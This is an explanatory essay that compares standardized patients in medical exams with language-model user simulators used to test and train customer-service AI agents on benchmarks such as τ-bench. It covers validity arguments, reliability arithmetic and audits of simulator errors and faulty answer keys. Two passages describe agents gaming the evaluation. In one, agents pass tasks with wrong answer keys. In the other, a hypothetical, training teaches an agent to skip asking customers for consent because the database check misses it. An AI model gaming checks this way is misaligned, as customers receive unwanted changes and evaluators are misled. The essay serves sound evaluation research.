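# Simulated People as Tests and Training Partners for AI Agents: What Standardized Patients Show About Validity

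## How standardized patients and user simulators work

A standardized patient is a person trained to play a patient from a fixed script, so that different clinicians meet the same case. Medical schools have used standardized patients to teach and examine students since the 1960s. Developers now test AI agents in a similar way. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to take actions, such as changing a booking, as well as talk. To test how an agent handles customers, developers usually have a second language model, called a user simulator, play the customer.

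Standardized patients and user simulators are both used to draw conclusions about how someone, or an AI agent, would perform with real patients or customers. Testing specialists call this step from simulated to real people extrapolation. Validity is how far the evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score. Medical educators have had about sixty years longer than AI researchers to learn when such conclusions are justified.

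### Standardized patients

The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first standardized patient, Rose McWilliams, in a neurology course at the University of Southern California in 1963. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, Barrows had noticed that people rarely watched medical students examine patients, so the students' errors could persist. The idea also came from a real patient in a neurology board examination, who took revenge on a hostile, rough examinee by moving his Babinski sign (an abnormal reflex of the big toe) from one foot to the other. If a patient could change neurological findings at will, a healthy person could perhaps learn to produce them.

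McWilliams played "Patty Dugger", a woman with multiple sclerosis and paralysed legs, whom Barrows modelled on a patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. She learned to simulate the paralysis, abnormal reflexes, partial loss of sensation and blindness in one eye, as well as the real woman's anxiety. Barrows gave her a checklist for recording what each student did. In 1964 Barrows and Stephen Abrahamson, who directed the university's research in medical education, published the method under the name "programmed patient". Many colleagues thought it undignified, and medical schools around the country complained to Barrows's dean.

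Barrows came to use the term "simulated patient", and held that a skilled clinician should be unable to detect the simulation. According to ASPE, the professional association of standardized patient educators, the word "standardized" came into use when schools began to use these patients for testing. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, treat the two words as ends of a scale. In a high-stakes examination, the patient must behave in nearly the same way for every candidate to keep the test fair, while in a teaching session the patient may respond more freely to the student.

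Lewis and colleagues list the contents of a script as the patient's situation and backstory, medical history, mood and manner, the signs to simulate, and cues. A small departure from the script can spoil a case. I.M. Matters' *The role of a lifetime in medical education* (2018) gives the example of a standardized patient playing a widow in her fifties with new diabetes, who slept badly and got up at night to use the bathroom. In the script, the widow had just started dating again. The standardized patient added that the man was much younger and that she was having the time of her life. An alert student might well then ask about her sexual history, and the student in this case never got to show any knowledge of diabetes.

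*Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation* describes the 16 hours of training that new standardized patients at the University of Pittsburgh complete before they specialize in any case. They learn to portray a role, give feedback and score a checklist. Lewis and colleagues ask educators to check that each person plays the role consistently and that different people play it the same way. They also ask for rehearsed ways of handling questions the script does not cover. Rating is a separate skill because the standardized patient often has to observe while acting and fill in the form afterwards.

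Examinations that use standardized patients grew out of dissatisfaction with an older format, in which students examined one patient at length and several briefly. Their results depended partly on which patients and examiners they happened to get. Harden, Stevenson and colleagues (1975), in *Assessment of Clinical Competence using Objective Structured Examination*, instead had students rotate through a series of set tasks. This became the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of short stations, many of them with standardized patients. *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* (Gleeson, 2026) dates the first examination called an OSCE to June 1977, when more than 100 final-year students in Dundee went through 20 stations in one morning. Examiners marked against prepared checklists, and one of them complained to Gleeson of "intellectual boredom".

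Licensing bodies then began using standardized patients in their examinations, in Canada in 1992 and in the United States in 2004. The American examination had twelve encounters of 15 minutes each. Its organizers permanently dropped it after the COVID-19 pandemic, but medical schools have kept their standardized patients. In *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, Flanagan and Cummings (2023) found that all but eight of 195 accredited US campuses advertised them.

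In all of these examinations the candidate knows that the patient is acting, but an unannounced standardized patient visits a working clinic without the clinician knowing which visit is the test. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) describe arranging 60 such visits to a large city clinic in New York. They hired actors who resembled the clinic's population and registered them as new patients, with clinic cards and made-up insurance details. Each actor spent four hours learning the case and three learning the checklist, then made a practice visit to a senior doctor. During the real visit, the actor carried a hidden audio recorder, and filled in the checklist only after leaving to avoid being identified. The staff knew that such visits would happen in the coming year, but not when.

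### User simulators

Developers trained dialogue systems with simulated users long before language models could play those users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice back to rule-based and statistical programs of the 2000s, which developers used to improve how a system chose what to say next.

The best-known test of the newer kind is τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service benchmark with a retail and an airline domain. The Greek letter stands for "tool-agent-user". The retail domain is a small mock shop with 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and 13 tools, six that only read the database and seven that change it.

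In an invented example, a user simulator is instructed to play Maria Keller, a customer in a hurry whose order of a desk lamp and a kettle has arrived. She wants to exchange the lamp for the black version but will take white if black is out of stock. The agent never sees this instruction, which also includes her email address. The simulator opens the conversation by asking to exchange a lamp. The policy requires the agent to identify the customer, so the agent asks for an email address, and the simulator supplies it. The agent then calls three tools in turn to find the customer's record, fetch the order, and list the versions of the lamp. It reports that black is unavailable and asks what the customer would like to do, and the simulator chooses white, as instructed. Before changing anything, the agent describes the exchange and the price difference and asks for a clear yes. Once the simulator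 agrees, the agent calls the exchange tool, which changes the order in the database. The simulator has nothing left to request, so it ends the conversation.

A program then compares the database with the state that the task's author marked as correct, in which the white lamp has been exchanged and nothing else has changed. If the agent has also exchanged the kettle, it fails, no matter how pleasant the conversation was. Some tasks include a second check, which *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) describes as whether the agent conveyed the essential information, such as a flight time or a point of policy. In those tasks, an agent can update the database correctly and still fail because it didn't tell the customer what they needed to know.

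Because the conversation differs on each run, Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds at the same task in all k attempts. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is only about 17% (0.8^8).

In the retail and airline tasks, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, which operate a mock phone. The agent may ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the simulator then has to do it. *τ²-Bench* builds these tasks from small parts, each with a function that creates a fault, one that repairs it and one that tests the result. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, another turns it off and a third checks that the phone has service. Combining the parts gives 2,285 possible tasks, of which the benchmark uses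 114. Some tasks also give the customer a persona, who may or may not be comfortable with the technology.

This design is still in use. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists a third version with 375 tasks, including some on banking, and *T1-Bench* (2026) similarly pairs a simulated customer with a tool-using assistant.

Zhou and colleagues point out that language models serve two purposes in these tests. They produce the user's side of the conversation, and they may also judge the agent, for instance by rating how efficient the conversation was or whether a customer would use the service again. A standardized patient with a checklist also does both. τ-bench uses its simulator only to produce the user's side and judges the agent by checking the database. The distinction matters for validity because a simulator might talk like a customer without rating the agent as a customer would,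 or the reverse.

A test like this needs little change to become a training method. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the choices in high-reward attempts more likely. The database check already provides a reward. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking with a user over several turns. In training, any peculiarity of the simulator shapes what the agent learns to do as well as distorting its score.

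Researchers can check a simulator against people by replacing it with a human role-player, a study participant who follows the same written task. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 role-players for τ-bench. One task was to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle through the same agent that the simulators talk to. A role-player types as people do but has no real trip to lose if the booking goes wrong, and is therefore closer to a standardized patient than to a real patient.

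### What can go wrong, and where the comparison is weak

An agent can score well in simulation and still serve real people badly for four reasons. The most obvious is poor realism, which means that the simulated person does not behave as a real person would in the same position. A simulator playing the customer Maria Keller might give her name, email address, order number and preferred colour in its first message, while a real customer in a hurry might write only "lamp is wrong" and wait.

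Distribution shift is a difference between the people or situations an agent meets in training or testing and those it meets in use. It can cause problems even when every role is played perfectly. Suppose every simulated customer writes about their own order. After launch, a fair number of messages come from people sorting out a delivery for an elderly parent whose email address they don't know, a situation the agent never met in training or testing.

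Leaked information is a subtler problem. The simulator's instruction contains privileged information, meaning facts that a real person in that role would not know or would not volunteer. Maria's fallback to white is one example, because a real customer may not have thought of it until the agent says that black is gone. If the simulator mentions it in the opening message, the agent never has to ask, and the score no longer measures whether the agent would have asked.

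The last risk, overfitting to the simulator, arises mainly in training. The agent gets better at handling one simulator in ways that do not help with real people. For example, if the simulator accepts whatever the agent proposes first, the agent can earn its reward without learning to lay out alternatives. Zhou and colleagues warn that agents may be optimized in a "wrong" direction.

Versions of all four also occur in medicine, so its evidence is useful. The comparison has limits, though, and two of them seem serious. A standardized patient is played by a human actor, who relies on human habits for whatever the script leaves out, such as how long to pause or how to react to a clumsy question. A user simulator fills the same gaps with the habits of a language model, and the agent it talks to is also a language model, sometimes the same one. The two may then understand each other more easily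 than either would understand a customer, for reasons unrelated to good service. Examinations that pair a human student with a human actor could not reveal quite this problem.

The other limit is repetition. A candidate in the old American licensing examination met twelve standardized patients. A training run that plays 100 tasks 100 times each puts the agent through 10,000 conversations with one simulator, and training adjusts the agent towards whatever that simulator rewards. Medical students also learn to play to the checklist, but none gets 10,000 attempts with the same actor. Findings from medicine about a single sitting of an examination therefore apply better to testing an agent than to training one.

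## The argument from a test score to a claim about real people

Suppose a company tests its customer-service agent on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, gets a score of 75%, and announces that "this agent resolves 75% of customers' requests". The customers in the test were played by a language model, so the announcement assumes that the result carries over to real people. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, treats the step from a score to such a claim as an argument. Whoever makes the claim should write down its assumptions and then look for evidence on the most doubtful ones. On this view, no test is valid in itself. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

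### Kane's four steps

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to Kane's framework for medical educators, divides the argument into four inferences. Scoring turns what someone did into a number. Generalization is the step from that number to how they would likely do across the whole test setting, including cases they weren't given. Extrapolation is the step to how they likely perform in the real world, and implications is the step to a decision based on the result.

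For the customer-service agent, the scoring step assumes that a correct final database means a resolved request. To support this, someone has to read a sample of conversations and judge whether each pass or failure was deserved. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get a clear yes before it exchanges an item, but an agent that skips the question leaves the database in the same state as one that asks, so both pass. An agent can also fail unfairly, for instance if the simulator asks for the wrong colour. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain that the program checks whether the agent conveyed required information by searching its messages for a fixed piece of text. A correct answer that is worded differently could therefore count as a failure.

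Generalization assumes that the agent would also score about 75% on other tasks of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify this step for machine-learning benchmarks: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. All three are doubtful here. Anyone can download the tasks, so a newer model may have been trained on them. The shop is imaginary, so the tasks are not a random sample of real customers' messages. With only 115 tasks, even a random sample would give a score of 75% a standard error of about 4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 83%.

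Extrapolation is the step from an agent's performance with simulated customers to its performance with real ones. The most direct evidence would come from having the same agent serve real customers and counting the requests it resolves. Medical educators have often relied on less direct evidence. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, examined a checklist for residents practising lumbar punctures (drawing fluid from the lower spine with a needle) on a model. They found reasonable evidence for scoring and generalization, but no direct comparison between simulated and real procedures. Of the 417 studies of simulation-based tests in their earlier review, 73% compared experts with novices, and almost half of those offered no other evidence. Only 31% of the 417 studies compared the scores with a separate measure.

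Comparing experts with novices is weak evidence because experts are better at many things. Cook and Hatala imagine a test of suturing that measures only sterile technique. Senior doctors would still outscore students, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the test measured suturing. *Assessing the validity of an OSCE* (Dizon, Malcolm and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of this kind for an examination on rare hormonal conditions, in which endocrinology residents averaged 69% and junior residents in general medicine 42%. The same objection applies to defending τ-bench on the ground that newer models score higher. Newer models are better at following instructions, calling tools and perhaps talking to other language models, and any of these could raise the score.

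Even if the 75% held for real customers, the implications step would still need its own evidence. Whether the company should use the agent depends on what happens to the other 25%. A customer loses a few minutes if the agent passes them to staff, but may lose much more if it wrongly cancels their order. The evidence needed also changes with the decision. Cook and Hatala judge the lumbar puncture checklist good enough for deciding whether a resident may attempt the procedure on a patient under supervision, but they would not accept the same evidence for certifying neurologists to do it alone.

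Salaudeen and colleagues also distinguish claims about a criterion, which someone can measure directly, from claims about a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning. They give the example of a developer who presented τ-bench as a proxy for "agentic tool use", which is a construct. To defend that claim, the developer would need a theory of what the ability consists of and how it relates to other abilities. The company's claim, "resolves 75% of customers' requests", concerns a criterion, which makes it easier to test than it may look. A company with real customers can count resolved requests, and if the test predicts that count well, it is useful for that purpose even if nobody can say exactly what ability it measures.

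Later work has mostly extended this approach to longer chains of inference. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* uses "extrapolation" for the step from one benchmark to others, and adds a separate step from benchmarks to a task in general. Neither step covers the customers of a particular shop, so a τ-bench score that agreed with scores on several other simulated benchmarks would still lack the evidence Kane asks for. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models automated evaluation as a series of stages whose weaknesses compound.

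### Case specificity and the size of a test

In medicine, generalization was much harder than the inventors of standardized patients had reason to expect. Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) compared candidates' results in the morning and afternoon sessions of one examination. Different examiners agreed acceptably well about the same performance. But generalizability from one session to the other was only 0.30 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect, so candidates who did well in the morning often did not do well in the afternoon.

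Doing well on one case is a poor predictor of doing well on the next, which medical educators call case specificity. *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) reports that this occurs even when two patients have the same diagnosis but describe different complaints. *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation* (Schauber, Hecht and Nouns) notes that 60% to 70% of the variation in scores often remains unexplained.

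The name "case specificity" may be misleading. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analysed written examinations taken by 6,342 graduating Canadian medical students, with about 35 cases each and one or more questions per case. About 80% of the error came from differences between questions about the same patient, and relatively little from differences between patients. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, suggest that the phenomenon, on which psychologists have built theories of clinical reasoning, may be partly an artefact of imprecise measurement. The dispute matters more for those theories than for the practical advice, which is to collect many observations before judging anyone.

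Suppose two agents both score 75% on a test. One always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 75% chance of succeeding on every task. Their chances of succeeding at a randomly chosen task eight times in a row are 75% and 10%. Repeating the same tasks would distinguish the two agents. To estimate how often the first agent would fail on tasks outside the test, we would have to test it on more tasks, because its failures depend on the task.

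The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the benefit of more observations. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between those tested. If one observation has reliability r, the average of n similar observations has reliability

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

*Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) collects reliability figures for several testing times, including 0.54 for a one-hour OSCE. From that figure, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.70 for two hours, 0.82 for four and 0.90 for eight. The published figures are 0.69, 0.82 and 0.90. To reach 0.80, which examiners often treat as the minimum, an OSCE would have to last about three and a half hours.

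Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that the OSCE's reliability came mainly from the number of patients and examiners each student met, rather than from the standardization that many people had credited. Unannounced standardized patients, whose visits are much less controlled, reached a reliability of 0.61 in an hour. That figure and the OSCE's each come from a single study, so the small difference between them means little, but the looser setting clearly did not ruin reliability. In a 1990 report that Vu and Barrows cite, van der Vleuten and Swanson similarly recommended assigning a limited number of examiners to more cases instead of having several examiners watch each one.

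### Where the variation in a score comes from

The formula assumes that the extra observations are as varied as the ones a tester wants to generalize to. When scores vary for several reasons, testers estimate how much variance each reason contributes. Dizon and colleagues did this for their ten residents and five stations. Differences between residents in the same specialty had a variance of 0.60. Another 1.05 came from random error and from residents doing unexpectedly well or badly at particular stations. Averaging over five stations reduces the 1.05 to 0.21, so the reliability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.21), or 0.74. With seven stations it would be 0.80. Ten residents are too few for precise estimates, but the arithmetic is the same for larger groups.

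An agent's score varies mainly with the agent, the task, the simulator and the run. Seshadri and colleagues provide evidence about the last two. They kept the agent fixed (OpenAI's GPT-4o) and ran τ-bench's retail tasks three times with each of four models playing the customer. The agent's success rate averaged 67.0%, 67.8%, 71.3% or 75.9%, depending on the simulator. From these figures, the choice of simulator contributes a standard deviation of very roughly 4 points and repeated runs about 3. The score was highest with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, but the researchers could not tell whether that model was a more capable simulator or had seen the benchmark in training.

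The experiment tested only one agent, so it could not show whether an easy simulator helps all agents equally. This matters a great deal when comparing agents. The table illustrates why by dividing the variance of a single pass-or-fail conversation at an average success rate of 75%. The figures for simulators and runs roughly match those of Seshadri and colleagues, and the others are invented.

| Source of variation | Variance | Affects a ranking when all agents take the same test? | Averages out over |
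|---|---|---|---|
| Overall skill of the agents | 0.0050 | This is what the test should detect | |
| Tasks that are harder for every agent | 0.0600 | No | Tasks |
| Simulators that are harder for every agent | 0.0007 | No | Simulators |
| Agents that are better at different tasks | 0.0300 | Yes | Tasks |
| Agents that do better with different simulators | 0.0007 | Yes | Simulators |
| Chance differences between runs | 0.0911 | Yes | All conversations |

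With 100 tasks, one simulator and one run, the reliability of a ranking is 0.72. Ten runs with the same simulator raise it to 0.82 but require 1,000 conversations per agent. Five simulators with one run each raise it to 0.89 with only 500. The variance due to particular pairings of agent and simulator looks tiny compared with the other sources of variance, but it shrinks only when the tester adds simulators.

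A tester who uses only one simulator would also overestimate reliability. Some agents would do well because they suit that simulator, and the tester would count this as skill because there is no other simulator to compare. After ten runs, the reliability would appear to be 0.94 instead of 0.82.

### Reliable tests that support the wrong conclusion

The same mistake can make a test almost perfectly reliable and still lead the tester to choose the wrong agent. Suppose agent A succeeds 85% of the time when customers give all their details at once, but only 50% when it has to ask for them. Agent B's rates are 78% and 70%. If every simulated customer gives full details, A will beat B in almost any sufficiently large test, and adding more conversations will make the tester more confident in A. But if half of the real customers leave something out, B will resolve 74% of all real requests and A about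 68%.

Cook and Hatala give a medical example of a sound measurement leading to a wrong decision. The PSA blood test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help. It is still useful for monitoring men already treated for the cancer.

Unreliability causes a different problem, since it can make a valid test look invalid. Random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

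observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the real-world measure).

Vu and Barrows found that most large examinations with standardized patients had a reliability of around 0.50 to 0.60. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.55, and a measure of the same doctors' work with real patients has a reliability of 0.50. Even if the two measured the same skill, their observed correlation would be about 0.52. An observed correlation of 0.35 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.67.

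Researchers who correct correlations in this way should also report the uncorrected figure. The corrected figure describes error-free measures, which no licensing board has. A board must decide from actual scores, so the 0.35 is the figure it can rely on. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same language model plays the customer in one test and judges the agent's work in another, its peculiarities may affect both results and make the correlation too high even before it is corrected.

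### Ranking, absolute estimate and reward

Developers use scores from simulated conversations to choose between agents, to estimate how often an agent will succeed, and to train it. An error that is harmless for one of these purposes can be serious for another.

Claims that rank agents are the least demanding. If a simulator inflates every agent's score by 10 points, the best agent still comes first. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers made a new version of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedure. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Other image benchmarks gave similar results, so Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better but not about exact error rates.

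It would be risky to assume the same of user simulators. A photograph stays the same whichever model classifies it, but a simulated customer responds to what the agent says. An agent that writes in long, orderly paragraphs may suit a language model better than it suits a hurried person, and that would change the agents' ranking as well as their scores.

An absolute estimate such as "75% of customers' requests" also requires the test to have the right level of difficulty. For the residents whom Dizon and colleagues tested, reliability falls from 0.74 to about 0.61 when the difficulty of the particular stations counts as error, as it must if a score is to be interpreted without comparing it to other candidates' scores. The estimate also depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that succeeds at 90% of simple requests and 50% of complicated ones scores 75% on a test in which five eighths of the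 requests are simple. In a shop where nine tenths are simple, it would resolve 86%. A test can therefore rank agents in the right order and still give the wrong success rates. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), which compares language models' ratings of manuscripts with human ones, measures agreement on order and agreement on level separately for this reason. Seshadri and colleagues use a calibration error to measure how far success rates with simulated and human users differ.

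A training reward can be useful despite a constant error, because adding the same amount to every attempt doesn't change which attempts did best. But it has to be right about individual conversations, including kinds that no current agent produces. For example, the database check doesn't detect when an agent exchanges an item without first asking the customer for a yes. If all of today's agents ask, this flaw has no effect on their ranking. In training, however, asking adds a turn in which the simulator may say something confusing, so attempts that skip the question may pass slightly more often. Reinforcement learning would then teach the agent to stop asking, and real customers who would have refused after hearing the price would get exchanges they did not want. Salaudeen and colleagues argue more generally that further training may become "teaching to the test" if the test does not accurately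 measure the ability developers care about.

### What theory leaves open

A tester can use Kane's framework to identify which comparison is missing, but must still make that comparison to learn the result. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that extrapolation rests mainly on empirical evidence. No formula gives the size of the gap between simulated and real customers, or shows whether it is the same for every agent. Nor can a tester reliably judge from how convincing a simulator seems whether it ranks agents correctly.

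The theory also sets no fixed amount of evidence as enough. Cook and Hatala say the amount needed depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, which is a matter of judgment. They add that evidence applies, strictly speaking, only to the purpose, setting and group for which it was collected, though in practice educators use evidence from similar settings. Medical schools can do this with some confidence because each year's students are much like the previous year's. A developer who replaces the model behind the agent or the simulator has less reason to expect an earlier comparison with real people to hold.

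## Audits of whether the role is played as written

Researchers in both fields have compared what performers did with their written roles, because a departure from the script can change the case a candidate meets.

### Standardized patients

Medical schools long took it for granted that standardized patients were in fact standardized. Tamblyn (1989), in *The Use of Standardized Patients in the Measurement of Clinical Competence*, was the first to measure how accurately they presented their cases. She collected video recordings of 839 encounters between medical students and 89 standardized patients, from examinations that the University of Manitoba and Southern Illinois University organized together in 1987 and 1988. Teachers had built each case on a real patient and listed the clinical features that mattered. Trained raters watched the recordings and marked whether the standardized patient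 presented each feature correctly. The accuracy score was

100 × features presented correctly / features that came up.

A feature did not count if the student never asked about it or examined for it. Raters scored unclear responses in the standardized patient's favor, so the scores may be slightly too high.

Only 13 of the 89 standardized patients made no errors in presenting their case, but average accuracy was high. In the 1987 recordings, which covered 49 standardized patients and 15 cases, it was 90%. Of those 49 people, 26 scored at least 95% and seven scored below 75%. Longer roles were not always played less accurately. The case of a woman with unexplained jaundice had 31 features and an average accuracy of 98.7%, while a sore throat case with 11 features averaged 71.5%. Accuracy could also differ between people who had the same trainer and played the same case. Two who were trained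 to present diabetic nerve damage scored 95% and 74%.

Standardized patients had the most difficulty portraying physical signs and mood. Tamblyn reports that they got these features, only 22 of the 250, wrong on more than half of the occasions that raters could judge. Of the 116 features that a standardized patient got wrong at least once, 38 were wrong every time and 78 were wrong intermittently. The consistent errors probably come from training, and they can bias a comparison because everyone who meets the same standardized patient faces the same altered case. The intermittent errors mainly make scores less precise. Students tended to score higher with the less accurate standardized patients, so a school could not assume that a poor portrayal only put students at a disadvantage.

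*Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, a later audit of four stations in high-stakes examinations, found a similar weakness. Standardized patients with the same trainer mostly said the same things but differed in their facial expressions. The physicians who rated the recordings could not always see enough to judge, and the camera angle made their ratings inconsistent in an emergency case that required the patient to become gradually more lethargic.

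In *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* (2002), Luck and Peabody checked how accurately standardized patients record what a clinician did. They sent actors unannounced to four primary care clinics in California, where 144 doctors had agreed to receive such visits at some point. Each actor carried a hidden audio recorder and completed a checklist of 35 to 45 items immediately after the visit. An independent reviewer scored a transcript of the visit using the same criteria. The 40 usable recordings, one per actor, provided 1,258 comparisons between the actors' checklists and the reviewer's scores.

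The actor and the reviewer agreed on 91% of items. Actors gave credit for 95% of the things the doctor had done, but also for 15% of the things the doctor had not done. This undeserved credit accounted for about two thirds of all disagreements. Luck and Peabody attribute it to their own instruction to give the doctor the benefit of the doubt. The effect on a doctor's total was small. By their fitted line, a doctor who covered 60% of the checklist on the recording would score about 62%. The study could not check another 287 items from physical examinations because an audio recorder doesn't capture them, and it did not assess whether the actors portrayed their illnesses correctly.

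Tamblyn's results on scoring were less encouraging. When several standardized patients scored the same videotaped encounters, the correlation between raters was 0.41, and some raters were consistently more generous than others. This correlation can't be compared directly with a percentage of matching items, because raters can agree on most items and still disagree about which students were better, which is what an examination usually has to decide.

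Pangaro, Worth-Dickstein and colleagues (1997), in *Performance of 'standardized examinees' in a standardized-patient examination of clinical skills*, ran the check from the examinee's side. They trained medical residents to play students who perform at a specified level, so that the organizers would know in advance what a correct checklist should contain. A developer could similarly run a scripted agent with known faults through a benchmark to see whether the test detects them.

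### User simulators

Barres and colleagues counted the mistakes of the simulated customers in τ²-bench by hand. Two annotators reviewed each conversation alongside the simulator's instructions and any actions on the mock phone. They labeled an error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, for instance because the customer asked for something that contradicted its goal, and benign otherwise. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent.

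| Tasks | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% |

At the retail rate, even a flawless agent would fail about one conversation in eight. Barres and colleagues credit the better result in telecom to the mock phone, which limits what the customer can do and see. The drop in total errors from 20 to 8 is fairly convincing, but the drop in critical errors from 6 to 3 could easily be chance.

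Later audits found fewer serious mistakes. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests agents that must search a body of documents, had two annotators with customer service experience check 194 conversations, and they found a critical error in only 4. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports that 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) were wrong. That rate is per reply, and the rate per conversation would be higher. If errors occur independently, a conversation with ten replies has about a 12% chance of containing at least one.

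Simulators often err by omitting details. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that query health records, omitted details made up 41.8% of the errors that forced a conversation to be rerun. Another 19.5% came from simulators ending the conversation too early, and 15.6% from actions the instructions did not mention. Prompting a simulator to review and correct its own message sometimes replaced one kind of error with another.

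Dividing errors into critical and benign is a flawed check on validity because it catches mistakes that make a task impossible but counts mistakes that make the task easier as benign. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) avoid this problem by scoring the simulator separately from the agent. For each task, a language model wrote several criteria from the customer's private instructions, and a different model reviewed them. The simulator passes a conversation only if it meets every criterion that applies.

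Across seven simulators and 375 tasks, the simulator broke its instructions for playing the customer in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. Most often it gave information before the agent asked for it. The agent passed one telecom conversation even though the simulated customer never operated the phone and only said that it was turning off airplane mode and then that it had waited a bit.

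This audit also has a weakness, because the same language model wrote the criteria and did the grading. Jain and Sandhu checked the model's grades against the telecom logs, which automatically record whether the customer made the required changes to the phone. In 54 conversations the customer failed to make at least one of these changes, but the grader passed 23 of those conversations on every criterion. Correcting for this would lower the simulators' telecom scores by 1 to 7 percentage points without changing their ranking.

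These results can't be compared directly with Tamblyn's to judge whether actors or language models follow a script better, because the scores have different units. Tamblyn's 90% is a share of individual features, while Jain and Sandhu fail a whole conversation for one error. With between five and six criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 97% of the time would pass only about 84% of conversations.

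People who play the customer make mistakes too. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) sorted failed τ²-bench conversations by whether the agent, the user or the test environment was mainly responsible. A language model proposed the labels and a researcher checked them. When humans played the customer, the agent succeeded in 61% of conversations. Excluding failures caused mainly by the user or the environment raised the success rate to 75%, which implies that nearly half of the failures were not mainly the agent's fault.

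### Faulty tasks and answer keys

A test can give the wrong result even when the simulator follows its instructions perfectly. Suppose the answer key for Maria Keller's exchange lists the white lamp, although the database shows that the black one she prefers is in stock. An agent that correctly sends her the black lamp will fail. Improving the simulator would not fix this, so an audit has to separate such faults from role-play mistakes. Barres and colleagues looked for faults in the software and the tasks before counting the simulator's errors.

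Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard for AI agents, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the airline's policy and ambiguous descriptions. Some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the requested action impossible. Princeton HAL now uses the remaining 26 tasks for its main results.

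These faults can raise scores as well as lower them. An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and failed all the faulty ones would score 52%. One agent on the leaderboard for the original set scores 58.8%, so it must pass some of the faulty tasks. When a task has a wrong answer key, an agent may pass by making the same mistake as the task's author.

Small faults can matter a great deal because success depends heavily on a few actions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs on τ-bench. Each additional deviation in an action that changes the database reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. One incorrect database change in an answer key can therefore reverse a task's result.

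Zhou and colleagues used the original tasks despite such problems when they compared simulators with human role-players. Both groups got the same tasks, so a faulty answer key should affect both. This protects the comparison reasonably well, but the absolute success rates remain unreliable. In March 2026 the maintainers of Barres and colleagues' benchmark released corrected tasks as τ³-bench and marked the original τ-bench code as outdated. Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not directly comparable, even if the agent and simulator are the same.

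### Changing the simulator

Another way to audit simulators is to give several of them the same role, as Seshadri and colleagues did in τ-bench's retail tasks. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With three runs for each simulator, the 8.9-point gap is about three times its standard error, so chance differences between runs probably don't explain it.

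Results varied least between runs when GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, compared with 3.3 when Sonnet 3.7 played the customer. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that a closer match between the two models may make results more stable, but three runs are too few to establish this. If they are right, a stable score is weak evidence of a good simulator, because it may only reflect the similarity between the two models.

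Jain and Sandhu repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Each simulator played every task once. The table gives averages over the four kinds of task, and the last column shows the share of conversations in which the simulator met all its criteria.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success | Customer followed its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
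| Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
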